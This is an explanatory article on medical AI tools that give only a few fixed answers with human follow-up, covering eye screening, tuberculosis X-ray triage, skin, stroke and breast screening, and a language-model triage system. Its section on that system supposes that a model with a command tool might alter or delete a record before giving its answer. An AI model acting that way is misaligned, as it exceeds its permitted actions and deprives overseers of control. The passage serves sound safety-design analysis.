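# AI Tools That Give a Single Yes-or-No Decision and Require Human Follow-up

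## What these tools do and why they are thought to be safe

Some AI tools can return only one of a few fixed answers, such as "refer" or "do not refer", and a person or a further test then takes over. Hospitals and clinics use them to screen eyes, skin and breasts and to find strokes on scans. Schools use them to look for weapons. Police forces, insurers, child-protection agencies and courts use similar designs. People usually argue that such a tool is safe because it does very little, can go wrong in only a few ways, and is followed by a competent person. The strength of that argument depends on details that are most fully documented in eye screening for people with diabetes.

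### A visit to the eye camera

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms early on, when treatment works best, so people with diabetes should have an eye exam every year, but many skip it. MPR News' *How can we be sure artificial intelligence is safe for medical use?* (2019) describes the exam that Merdis Wells, 60, had in February 2019 at the diabetes clinic of the University Medical Center in New Orleans. Wells leaned into a camera, a nurse practitioner told her not to blink, and the exam was over after four flashes. Software called IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, made the screening decision, and Wells left with a referral for complete testing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised IDx-DR the year before as the first device to make a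 screening decision without a clinician reading the images.

The ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff founded the company behind the software. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the software reaches its decision. The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. An algorithm checks whether the photographs are good enough. If they are not, the operator gets three attempts, then widens the pupils with eye drops and gets three more. Once the photographs pass, a separate algorithm searches them for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines the findings into one verdict.

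According to *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), a notice from the American College of Physicians, the clinic receives one of two reports: "detected", for more than mild retinopathy, with an instruction to send the patient to an eye-care professional, or "negative", with an instruction to screen again in a year. If the photographs never pass the quality check, the clinic gets no result.

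In *Indications for Use*, the maker, Digital Diagnostics, says what the clinic should do after each answer. After "detected", the clinic should refer the patient to an eye-care provider immediately. After "not detected", it should strongly encourage the patient to test again at an appropriate time. After no result, it should always retest or refer at once, because a disease such as a cataract may have spoiled the photograph. Patients with the mild grade of retinopathy get the same "not detected" answer as patients with none, so that answer does not mean the eye is healthy.

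Other products have slightly more possible results. EyeArt, a rival tool, also reports whether the disease threatens the patient's vision, which gives it four possible outcomes. Diaz, Seifert and colleagues (2025) describe a trial of EyeArt in *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI*. In their protocol, the clinic processes a referral within 24 hours of any positive result and within 72 hours of an ungradable one, and a patient with a fully negative result comes back in 12 months.

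### Bounded output, follow-up and human review

A bounded output is one limited to a short, fixed list of answers. Follow-up is any later step that the answer triggers, such as a specialist visit, a laboratory test or a repeat screening. Human review is narrower and means that a person examines the same case and can overrule the tool. Wells's visit to an ophthalmologist is human review, because the ophthalmologist looks at the same eyes and may find nothing wrong. A repeat screening in 12 months is follow-up without human review. The clinicians' role in the protocol of Diaz and colleagues falls somewhere between the two. They must approve each referral, but primary care clinicians often do not feel able to judge a retina, so their approval is mostly administrative.

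An answer is unreviewed if no person looks at the case afterwards and the tool's decision stands. In eye screening this is normally the "no", though some designs in other fields leave a different answer unchecked. The New Orleans clinic was an exception in its first weeks, when a nurse practitioner looked at Wells's photographs herself as a check on the software. Michigan Public's *As Artificial Intelligence Moves Into Medicine* (2019) describes another patient there, Kim Hilliard, whose nurse practitioner went through the images with her before the referral. The design does not require a nurse practitioner to look at the images. *AI powered fundus cameras diagnose diabetic retinopathy* explains that at the Cleveland Clinic, support staff start a robotic camera from a touch screen and no specialist takes part.

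Manufacturers call such tools autonomous, which Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore* defines as able to make clinical and diagnostic decisions without a physician's involvement. That definition fits the reading of the images but not the patient's care as a whole. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* is more exact in saying that no physician reviews the images at the point of care and that the tool selects people for referral to a specialist without giving a final diagnosis.

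Unlike a yes-or-no tool, a chatbot that gives medical advice can produce any sentence, so nobody can list all its possible answers in advance. An agent, meaning software that acts by itself, would go further and book the appointment or change the prescription. The difference between a yes-or-no tool and an agent can be small. In the protocol of Diaz and colleagues, a positive result makes the records system generate the referral automatically, and the clinician's approval keeps a person involved between the result and the action.

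Unlike a yes-or-no tool, a risk score such as 37 out of 100 leaves the reader to decide where worry should begin. Most yes-or-no tools also compute a score internally, but the developer has already chosen the threshold, the cut-off that turns the score into a yes or a no. Some medical software gives no verdict on what to do. eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* sets out one such class in the US rules, which only supplies information about a lesion to help the user characterise it. Triage software changes the order in which people look at cases but removes none from the queue.

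### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The numbers are invented.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool answers "yes" | 90 (correct) | 180 (false alarms) | 270 |
| Tool answers "no" | 10 (misses) | 720 (correct) | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Each is calculated within a column of the table, so each starts from people whose condition is already known.

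Patients and clinicians have an answer and want to know whether to believe it. The predictive value of a "yes" is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, here 90 of 270, or one in three. The predictive value of a "no" is 720 of 730, or nearly 99%. Predictive values are easy to confuse with sensitivity and specificity. MPR News reported the FDA's 85% target for IDx-DR as the share of disease findings that had to be correct, but the target was for sensitivity. In the table above, the predictive value of a "yes" is 33%, while sensitivity is 90%.

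Predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. In a population where only 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, the same tool finds 9 of them and raises 198 false alarms, so about 4% of its "yes" answers are correct. Anyone who uses a medical design to look for something very rare, such as a gun in a school bag, will face the same problem.

The developer can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. Lowering it might reduce the misses from 10 to 5 but raise the false alarms from 180 to 300. Whether that change is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of error and on who is there to catch it, so the question cannot be settled by statistics.

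Measuring a tool's accuracy requires knowing who has the disease. Studies determine this with a reference standard, which FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. For some conditions, experts don't agree on such a method. A study can then report only how often the tool agrees with some other method, and the FDA points out that two tests can agree and both be wrong. Even with a good reference standard, a study can only estimate the tool's accuracy, as EQUATOR Network's *Estimates of accuracy* explains for medical studies in general. Studies with fewer participants give less precise estimates.

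The "no result" answer does not fit into the table. The FDA guidance advises against discarding such cases and suggests, as one option, calculating every measure twice, once with the unclear results counted as positive and once with them counted as negative. If the example included 50 more people without a result, 10 of them with the disease, counting them as "yes" would give a sensitivity of about 91% and a specificity of about 77%. Counting them as "no" would give about 82% and 81%. Which pair applies to a given clinic depends on what its staff do. If they refer everyone without a result, as the label for LumineticsCore allows, "no result" works like a "yes". If they do not follow up, it works like a "no", and 10 more people with the disease go home without a referral.

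### The safety argument in six premises

The argument for this design has six premises.

1. The tool has so few possible answers that people can list its errors and count them.
2. The costlier error falls on an answer that a person checks, or it is rare enough on the unreviewed answer.
3. Someone has measured the error rates in the conditions of use.
4. The person who follows up can detect the tool's errors and overrule them.
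5. The follow-up takes place.
6. Use stays within the tested bounds.

Any one of these six can fail while the others hold. Most have counterparts in the FDA's 2018 reasoning about IDx-DR, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, and in the agency's regulation for this type of device, which appears in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*. Three manufacturers, AEYE Health, Digital Diagnostics and Eyenuk, now have products under that regulation, according to the FDA device database.

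The FDA's table of risks reflects premise 1, that people can list and count the errors. It has only three entries: a false positive that leads to unnecessary procedures, a false negative that delays treatment, and an operator who fails to supply usable images. The regulation therefore requires sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values across the range of possible outputs. But a list of wrong answers can leave out some harms. The software in New Orleans replaced a service that had also checked for glaucoma, another cause of blindness. A patient with glaucoma but no retinopathy gets a correct "no", which counts as a success in the two-by-two table even though the glaucoma goes undetected.

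Eye screening meets only the weaker half of premise 2. The more harmful error is missed disease, which occurs when the tool answers "no", and nobody reviews those answers. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that false alarms do little harm because an eye-care provider evaluates every referral, so a false alarm does not raise the risk of unnecessary treatment. That argument does not cover misses, so the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces gives three other reasons for accepting them: the tool's accuracy keeps misses few, retinopathy progresses slowly enough for a later screening to catch it, and some of the people whom the tool wrongly clears will see an eye doctor that year anyway. The last reason is weak, since the tool exists because so many people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. The slow progression of retinopathy is a much stronger reason, but it does not apply to tools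 that look for strokes or weapons.

Premise 3 concerns where the numbers come from. The regulation requires testing "under anticipated conditions of use", which for IDx-DR meant ordinary clinic staff with a few hours of training and no ophthalmologist present. A tool can do very well on photographs taken by professional photographers and worse on the ones it will receive in practice. The FDA guidance also describes studies that make a test look better than it is by including only very healthy and very sick people and leaving out the harder cases in between.

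Premise 4, that the reviewer can catch the errors, probably holds in eye screening, because an ophthalmologist examines the eye itself rather than relying on the four photographs the software used. A reviewer in another field may have only the same blurred image or case file that the software used, with its decision already attached. People then tend to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence should lead them to reject it, which psychologists call automation bias. Frequent false alarms can have the opposite effect and make reviewers pay less attention to the alarms. The FDA summary lists this "alarm fatigue" as a possible result of unnecessary referrals. The reviewer also needs the authority to reverse the decision, because spotting an error does not improve safety if the decision cannot be changed.

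Premise 5 is that the follow-up takes place, and the rules do little to ensure it. Under the eCFR text, the label must warn that it is "critical that the patient be advised to receive followup care", but the required warning goes no further than advice. The patient still has to get an appointment, pay for it, travel to it and turn up. If any of these steps fails, a correct "yes" does not protect the patient's sight. Diaz and colleagues plan for this in their trial by helping patients book appointments and recording who completes them.

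The bounds in premise 6 are the tool's intended use, meaning the population, equipment, users and purpose for which developers tested it and regulators authorised it. According to Digital Diagnostics, LumineticsCore is only for patients who are at least 22, have been diagnosed with diabetes and have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. It also excludes patients who are pregnant, have blurred vision or floaters, or have had laser treatment of the retina. The photographs must come from one model of camera, the Topcon NW400. The clinic is responsible for keeping to these limits, because retinal photographs do not show whether a patient is pregnant or has complained of floaters, and the software can return an ordinary "not detected" for a patient its label excludes.

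## What limiting the output to a few answers achieves

A tool with three possible answers can produce only six outcomes when it tests for a disease that is either present or absent. In their trial of IDx-DR, Abràmoff and colleagues reported how many of the 852 participants with a usable reference grading had each outcome.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| "Detected" | 173 | 65 |
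| "Not detected" | 25 | 556 |
| No result | 10 | 23 |

Premise 1, that people can list and count a tool's errors, refers to tables like this one. This table has a place for every mistake the software can make about diabetic retinopathy, and people could fill it in without understanding the software. That is useful because the company does not publish its source code.

### From photograph to verdict

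The software is much more complicated than its three answers. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, a program in the clinic sends the four photographs over the internet to a server, which analyses them. The first algorithm checks only whether the photographs are usable, with separate detectors for focus, colour balance, exposure and whether the right part of the retina is in view. If the photographs fail, the operator learns whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. In the trial, nearly two-thirds of participants needed only one set of four photographs, and about a quarter needed eye drops before the software could give a result.

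Photographs that pass go to a second group of detectors, one for each kind of damage. Most of these are convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to recognise visual patterns from examples. The developers trained them on more than a million small patches of retinal photographs. A separately trained algorithm combines the detectors' findings into a single result for the patient, and a preset threshold turns that result into "detected" or "not detected". During the trial, an outside contractor kept the software locked and the company had no access, so it could not move the threshold after seeing how patients scored.

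Abràmoff and colleagues see safety advantages in using separate detectors. Because the detectors partly overlap, a small disturbance in the image is less likely to cause errors in all of them, and the lesions they detect are the same in patients of every ethnicity. These may be good reasons to trust the software, but they don't come from limiting its output to a few answers. A single network that went straight from photograph to decision could have the same three outputs without those advantages.

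Limiting a tool to a few answers does not guarantee that its answers will be consistent. The FDA summary for IDx-DR gives separate evidence of consistency. Three operators with two cameras put 24 people through the whole procedure ten times each. Of the 235 sets of photographs good enough to analyse, only one produced a different result from the same person's other sets.

### Why "no result" has to be an answer

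If the software had only two answers, it would have to give one even for a photograph it could not read. Many of those photographs come from people with the disease. In the trial, 10 of the 33 participants without a result (30%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with about 24% of those with a result. The FDA summary gives 10 of 38. The numbers are too small to show that people without a result are at higher risk, but they give no reason to think these people are safe.

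Cataracts probably cause many of the unreadable photographs. The researchers excluded 73 participants from the main analysis because of unreadable photographs or for other reasons. Of these, 48% had a lens that was cloudy or that the graders could not assess, compared with 10% of the other participants.

The trial's main sensitivity figure, 87%, leaves out the people without a result. If clinics refer all of them, the tool and the clinic together catch 183 of 208 people with the disease, or 88%. If clinics send them home, the figure falls to 173 of 208, or 83%, which is below the FDA's 85% target.

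The label's strictest warning is that patients who still have no result after eye drops may have sight-threatening retinopathy and should see an eye-care provider.

### Where to put the threshold

A developer who can count both kinds of error still has to decide how many of each to accept. Suppose a tool could estimate the probability *p* that a patient has the disease. Let C_FP be the loss from a needless referral and C_FN the loss from a miss, both on the same scale, and assume that correct decisions add no loss.

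If the tool refers the patient, the referral is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it does not refer the patient, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Referring is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for referral is a 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, chance of disease. For 100 patients who each have a 5% chance of disease, referring everyone causes 95 needless referrals. Referring no one causes 5 misses, which are as bad as 95 needless referrals. Above 5%, referral is better even though most patients just above the threshold are healthy, so a sensible threshold can produce many false alarms.

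The formula requires a probability, but a tool's internal score may not be one. The probability of disease at a given score also depends, as predictive values do, on how common the disease is. Suppose a score is five times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. Where 10% of people have the disease, the odds before the test are 1 to 9, and the score raises them to 5 to 9, a probability of 36%. Where 1% have it, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 5 to 99, a probability of 4.8%. With a 5% threshold, the first patient should get a referral and the second should not, although their scores are identical. A developer who fixes one cut-off score for every clinic is in effect applying different probability thresholds in different places.

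The formula also does not determine how harmful each kind of error is. Somebody has to decide how many needless referrals are as bad as one case of avoidable blindness, and a clinic that buys a tool with a fixed threshold accepts the developer's decision.

### Tuberculosis programmes that choose their own threshold

The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays gives each image an abnormality score. The people who run the screening programme choose the score above which a person goes on to further tests. WHO's advisers compared three such products with human readers. They set each product to catch 90% of cases, then looked at its specificity, the share of people without tuberculosis whom it correctly ruled out. They found little difference between the software and the human readers.

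WHO therefore recommends that the software may replace human readers for people aged 15 and older, in populations where it recommends screening. The recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence, but WHO (2025) kept it in a newer guideline. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a repost of a WHO announcement, reports that six products have met WHO's standards. People who screen positive still need a confirmatory test before they start treatment. This is typically a laboratory test of sputum, the mucus a person coughs up, so the follow-up adds new evidence instead of relying on a second look at the same X-ray.

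WHO distinguishes between using the software to screen people who have not sought care and using it for people who come to a clinic with symptoms or risk factors. Usually fewer than 5% of the first group have tuberculosis, compared with 10–20% of the second, so the same score implies a lower probability of disease in the first group. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, reports that WHO advises programmes to choose a target sensitivity and then calibrate the score threshold on local data.

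The laboratory's capacity also matters. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a screening project in the Tondo area of Manila. The team began with a threshold of 25, at which the software would refer 35% of people, the same share as the project's radiologists had been referring. After two weeks referrals had risen to 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later the software was referring 32.6% of people, and the laboratory was finding tuberculosis in 4.9% of everyone screened. When the team then raised the threshold to 32, referrals dropped below 25% and the share of people screened who had confirmed tuberculosis dropped to 4.2%.

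Per 1,000 people screened, the last change saved at least 76 laboratory tests and came with 7 fewer confirmed cases. Some of that drop may be due to differences between the people screened before and after the change. If the threshold caused all of it, the project avoided roughly ten needless tests for each case it missed. By the formula, this is worthwhile only if missing a case is no worse than running about ten needless tests, which seems low for an infectious disease that can kill. But the formula covers only one patient at a time. If the laboratory is at capacity, a needless test may take the place of a useful one, and a false alarm then does much more harm than wasting the price of a test.

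The project cannot count the cases it missed, because people below the threshold did not get the laboratory test. This is a serious gap in premise 1. When the software can give only a few answers, people know which errors to look for, but they still have to test those who got a "no" to count the misses. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, a study in Uganda, identifies the scarcity of such tests as an obstacle to measuring the software's accuracy. The researchers asked for sputum from everyone who scored above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That low threshold catches many more of the potential misses, though people with the lowest scores still went untested.

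Software updates can also change a tool's errors without changing its list of possible answers. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, which covers South Africa and Lesotho, compared two versions of CAD4TB, the product the Manila project used. The newer version was more accurate, but the appropriate threshold differed by version and patient group. Both versions did worse on older people and on people who had had tuberculosis before. A programme that installs the new version but keeps its old threshold may miss a different share of cases, and its staff would not be able to tell from the "yes" and "no" answers.

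### What a yes or no leaves out

A "yes" does not show how serious or how certain the case is. In the IDx-DR trial, all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, got the same "detected" answer as the 65 people the system flagged wrongly. Professional guidelines that Abràmoff and colleagues cite call for immediate evaluation in severe cases but only more frequent check-ups in moderate ones. A clinic with a long waiting list cannot tell from the answer which patients it should see first.

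One remedy is to add a little more information. DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light on a suspicious patch of skin to help primary care doctors decide whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist. According to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *DermaSensor*, the device displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". If it displays "Investigate Further", it also gives a score from 1 to 10 for how closely the signal resembles that of a cancer.

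The score helps distinguish higher-risk patches from lower-risk ones. In the main trial, 61% of the patches that scored 10 were cancers or high-risk moles, compared with about 5% of those that scored 1 or 2. By the threshold formula, referring patients with a 5% risk makes sense if a missed cancer is about 20 times as bad as a needless referral. The FDA did not specify a ratio, but it accepted the device's very high rate of false alarms because it considered a miss, especially of a melanoma, much worse than a false alarm.

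"Monitor" comes without a score, which makes it look more definite than it is. Of the 291 patches in the trial that got this answer, 10 (3.4%) were cancers or high-risk moles, compared with 3.3% of patches with a score of 2. The device therefore gave opposite advice about two groups with nearly the same risk, and only the second group had a score to indicate how close the case was.

Extra detail can also suggest more precision than a device has. When doctors scanned the same patches again, "Monitor" results repeated in only 46% of cases, while "Investigate Further" results repeated in 95%. Scores from 1 to 8 were even less stable. A repeat scan gave the same number less than 38% of the time, so doctors should probably not read much into the difference between a 4 and a 6. The FDA judged this variability acceptable given the clinical results and had the figures put on the label.

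A yes-or-no answer also leaves out any disease that the tool does not look for. In the IDx-DR trial, the specialists who graded the photographs noted an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 participants. The software did not flag 6 of them. The specialists also found changes in the macula, the central part of the retina, in 26 participants, and the software did not flag 13. Some of those 13 may have had a form of macular degeneration for which doctors recommend supplements. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about 2 of the 819 participants who received a verdict may have had glaucoma and gone without a referral. They caution that they did not design the trial to measure this, and they defend the narrow focus by arguing that the case for screening is much weaker for glaucoma than for retinopathy.

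A patient who gets a "not detected" result may assume that all is well. The IDx-DR label is meant to prevent this, stating that the software does not screen for glaucoma and that people with diabetes should see an eye-care provider about it. The tuberculosis products that WHO's advisers reviewed also could not detect other lung diseases. WHO considers the ethical consequences to be different for people who came to a clinic because they felt ill. If their result is negative, a doctor should look for another cause, whereas someone screened in the street may simply go home.

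### A language model that can only answer "refer" or "do not refer"

All the tools described so far do one narrow job. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can write about almost anything, but a developer can instruct it to reply only "refer" or "do not refer". Because the model may not follow that instruction, the developer can enforce the limit with ordinary software that accepts those two replies and treats anything else as "no result". From the outside, the model then looks like any other yes-or-no tool.

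Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested a similar system, Sentinel, in *From Days to Minutes*. The remote-care company AnsibleHealth built it on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to review blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings that patients take at home. Sentinel assigns each reading one of four levels: emergency, urgent, monitor or not an issue. The researchers ran it on 500 past readings and compared its choices with the majority vote of three clinicians, leaving out 33 ties.

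If the two upper levels count as "yes" and the two lower ones as "no", the results fit into the usual two-by-two table. Sentinel flagged 92 of the 104 readings that the clinicians considered emergency or urgent and cleared 311 of the other 363, which makes 12 misses and 52 false alarms. Limiting the output therefore lets people count a language model's mistakes, as it did for IDx-DR.

The count needs some caution because the clinicians' vote is a judgement, not an independent test of what was wrong with the patient. Two physicians re-examined the 17 cases in which Sentinel's rating was furthest above the vote, and eventually agreed with Sentinel on all of them. That suggests the clinicians had been too relaxed, but checking only cases where Sentinel's rating was higher than the vote can only improve its record. All the authors work for the company, and the system made no decisions about patients'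 care during the study.

A tool's next answer can also be hard to predict even when its past errors can be counted. Kim and colleagues ran Sentinel five times on each of 100 readings, using the same patient data each time, and the level it chose varied for 17 of the readings. IDx-DR was more consistent even though its operators took new photographs each time. The comparison slightly disadvantages Sentinel because it had four levels to choose from, and some of the changes may not have crossed the line between "yes" and "no". The researchers also deliberately left the model's usual randomness switched on. Reducing it would probably make the answers more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate.

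The tools differ more in their inputs. IDx-DR receives four photographs from one model of camera. Sentinel can read diagnoses, prescriptions, clinical notes and records of phone calls, and it selects which of them to look up, making between 6 and 24 requests per reading. Two patients with the same blood pressure may get different answers because of a sentence in their notes. A test on 500 readings from a single day can cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs. A short list of answers limits the kinds of harm the model can do directly, but it does not make the model's choice among them easier to predict.

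Restricting the output to a few answers limits harm only if the final answer is the system's only effect on the world. Sentinel's tools included one for running commands on a computer, which it used in 53 of the 500 trials. The study ran offline on historical data, so there was little to damage. In a live system, a model with such a tool might change or delete a record before answering "not an issue". To limit harm, developers have to restrict what the system can do while it works as well as what it can answer.

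Sentinel picks one of four urgency levels and one of six types of follow-up, such as patient education or a clinical review. That makes 24 combinations, which people can still list and test. They can't do the same for everything a model might write in a free-text explanation. A model could correctly answer "do not refer" but add that the patient can stop taking a medicine, and that error would not appear in a table of sensitivity and specificity.

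An explanation can break the limit on the output, depending on who reads it. If the system stores the explanation for a later audit and shows the clinic only "refer" or "do not refer", the clinic can act only on that answer. If a nurse or a patient sees the explanation, it is in practice part of the output, and the tool is a chatbot whose replies begin with a yes or a no. Leaving out the explanation has a drawback, because a reviewer might have used it to spot a mistake in the reasoning. A developer can keep some of that benefit by offering a fixed list of reasons, such as "blood pressure well above this patient's normal range", and testing how often each one is correct.

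## Which answer a person checks

Premise 2 is that a person checks the answer where the more harmful error would occur, or that this error is rare enough if no one checks that answer. People often call follow-up mandatory even when it covers only one of the answers, as in eye screening. Other designs place the human check elsewhere, so two tools with the same accuracy can carry very different risks.

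### Five places to put the person

| Design | Example | After "yes" | After "no" | Error that can go unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow up only "yes" | Eye screening | A specialist examines the patient | The patient returns in a year | Missed disease |
| Read every case, some sooner | Stroke alerts | A specialist looks early | A radiologist reads the scan as usual | None, if the usual reading stays as good |
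| Review only "no" | Insurance approvals | The approval stands | A person decides | Wrongful approval |
| Advise a clinician who already suspects disease | DermaSensor | The doctor decides | The doctor decides | Disease the doctor never suspected |
| Set the number of readers | Breast screening, chest X-rays | One or two radiologists read the scan | One radiologist or nobody reads it | Missed disease, if nobody reads the scan |

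An insurer may let software approve requests but send every proposed refusal to a person. This reverses the eye-screening design, because the unreviewed answer is "yes" rather than "no". Reviewing refusals makes sense if a wrongful refusal is the worse error, since it may leave a patient without treatment, while a wrongful approval costs the insurer some money. Some laws on insurance refusals reflect this reasoning. But which error is worse depends on whose losses count and what the application is for. Wrongly approving a gun licence, for example, can do a lot of harm.

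Doctors use DermaSensor, the skin device, on patches they already find suspicious. The doctor always makes the decision, so a person formally reviews every answer, but the device matters only when it changes the doctor's mind. It may lead a doctor who had planned to wait to refer the patient instead, and so catch a cancer. But a "Monitor" result may also lead a doctor to drop a planned referral, and a few of the patches that get this answer are cancers. The device's accuracy figures do not show how many patients with these cancers would lose a planned referral.

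### The same tool in two populations

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, about the same as IDx-DR in its trial. The table shows the results of screening 1,000 people in a population where 23.8% have the disease, as in that trial, and in one where 5% do.

| Per 1,000 people | 23.8% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 208 | 44 |
| Cases missed | 30 | 6 |
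| Needless referrals | 71 | 88 |
| Healthy people cleared | 691 | 862 |
| Share of "yes" answers that are wrong | 25% | 67% |
| Share of "no" answers that are wrong | 4% | 0.7% |

As the disease becomes rarer, a larger share of the tool's errors are wrong "yes" answers, which a specialist can correct. Following up only "yes" answers therefore works better for screening a broad population than for testing people who already have symptoms. If 60% of the 1,000 people had the disease, the tool would miss 77 cases, and more than one in six of its "no" answers would be wrong.

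For someone who has the disease, though, the rarer setting is no safer, because the tool misses about one case in eight in both populations. The two ways of counting can give very different results. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, including one from India in which the software cleared about a million chest X-rays. Only 0.1% of the cleared X-rays were abnormal, but the software had missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal X-rays, or a third.

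Annual rescreening reduces the harm from a missed case when the disease progresses slowly. Each year's errors are probably not independent, because IDx-DR's answers are highly repeatable and an eye that has not changed will probably get the same wrong answer next year. If the errors were independent, the tool would catch 26 of the 30 missed cases a year later. Rescreening helps mainly because retinopathy becomes easier to detect as it slowly gets worse, and it helps only patients who come back.

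### Stroke software leaves every scan in the queue

When a clot in one of the brain's large arteries causes a stroke, doctors can often remove it through a catheter (thrombectomy), but the benefit shrinks with delay. Viz.ai's ContaCT, which the FDA authorised in 2018, checks CT angiograms, scans that show the blood vessels, for these blockages.

According to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, the hospital's system automatically sends the software a copy of the scan. The software traces the large vessels, measures how far the contrast dye extends along them and compares that distance with a fixed threshold. If the distance is below the threshold, the software sends an alert to a specialist's phone and provides a compressed preview. The specialist has to open the full-quality images before making any decision about care.

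On 300 past scans, half of them with a blockage, the software had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%. Those figures are almost the same as in the eye-screening example, but here a miss means that no alert goes out and a radiologist reads the scan as they would have without the software. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the specialist's time. The FDA made keeping the usual reading a defining feature of triage software. Under the rule, which FindLaw reproduces, the device "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and usual care remains the default for every case.

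The rule matters because the software misses some strokes more often than others. *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography* (2023) reports that Viz.ai's software detected 100% of blockages at the end of the internal carotid artery, 93% of those in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, and only 49% of those in the next segment. A hospital that relied only on the alerts would miss about half of the patients with blockages in that last segment.

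The protection also depends on doctors doing the usual reading as promptly and carefully as before. If software reorders a shared list instead of sending a separate alert, every scan that moves up pushes others down, and a stroke the software missed may wait longer than it would have without the software. Doctors may also come to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the scan is clear. The software is not intended for that use, and the result would be a "no" that nobody has reviewed.

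An alert is worth having only if treatment starts sooner. In the FDA's evidence, specialists were notified after an average of 7 minutes in 44 correctly flagged cases, compared with 59 minutes through the usual route. The gain in treatment time has been smaller. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial at four stroke centres in the Houston area. The centres switched on the alerts one after another, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the alerts cut the time from arrival to the start of the procedure by 11.2 minutes, from a median of 100 minutes.

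The researchers found no difference in how many patients regained their independence, but deaths fell from 31% of patients before the switch to 13% after it. Saving eleven minutes probably can't explain a drop that large, and the patients in the later group had somewhat less brain damage on their first scans. The centres received a messaging app along with the alerts, so easier communication may account for part of the time saved. The trial included only people who had a thrombectomy, so it left out strokes that both the software and the doctors missed.

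Most other studies compare a hospital before and after it installs the software. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* reports that the median time from scan to procedure at a Swedish hospital fell from 47 to 35 minutes after the region introduced a rival product. *CATalyze-AI* covers two smaller hospitals that send stroke patients elsewhere for thrombectomy. The time from arrival to the transfer request, the study's main outcome, did not clearly change, although the time from arrival to the procedure fell by about half an hour. Hospitals are always trying to treat strokes faster, so before-and-after studies tend to attribute the effects of other improvements to the software. The Houston study used a staggered, partly random design for this reason.

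### Fewer readers for each mammogram

Breast-screening programmes in Europe commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI software could safely reduce the number of readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software scored each examination, and that one radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores while two read those with high scores. About 90% went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

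Screening programmes usually can't tell how many cases they miss, and the tuberculosis project in Manila couldn't either. A breast-screening trial can estimate the number by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Not all of these are misses, because some tumours grow between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) covers nearly 106,000 women and reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

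The ratio between those rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the AI group narrowly met the standard.

Screening with AI also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This sensitivity is calculated only from known cancers, so finding more cancers raises it, even if they would never have caused harm. But sensitivity was also higher for invasive cancers, so harmless ones are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

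MASAI is strong evidence for using one reader instead of two when the software's score is low. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, with the software's marks to help, so the trial is not evidence for removing that reader as well.

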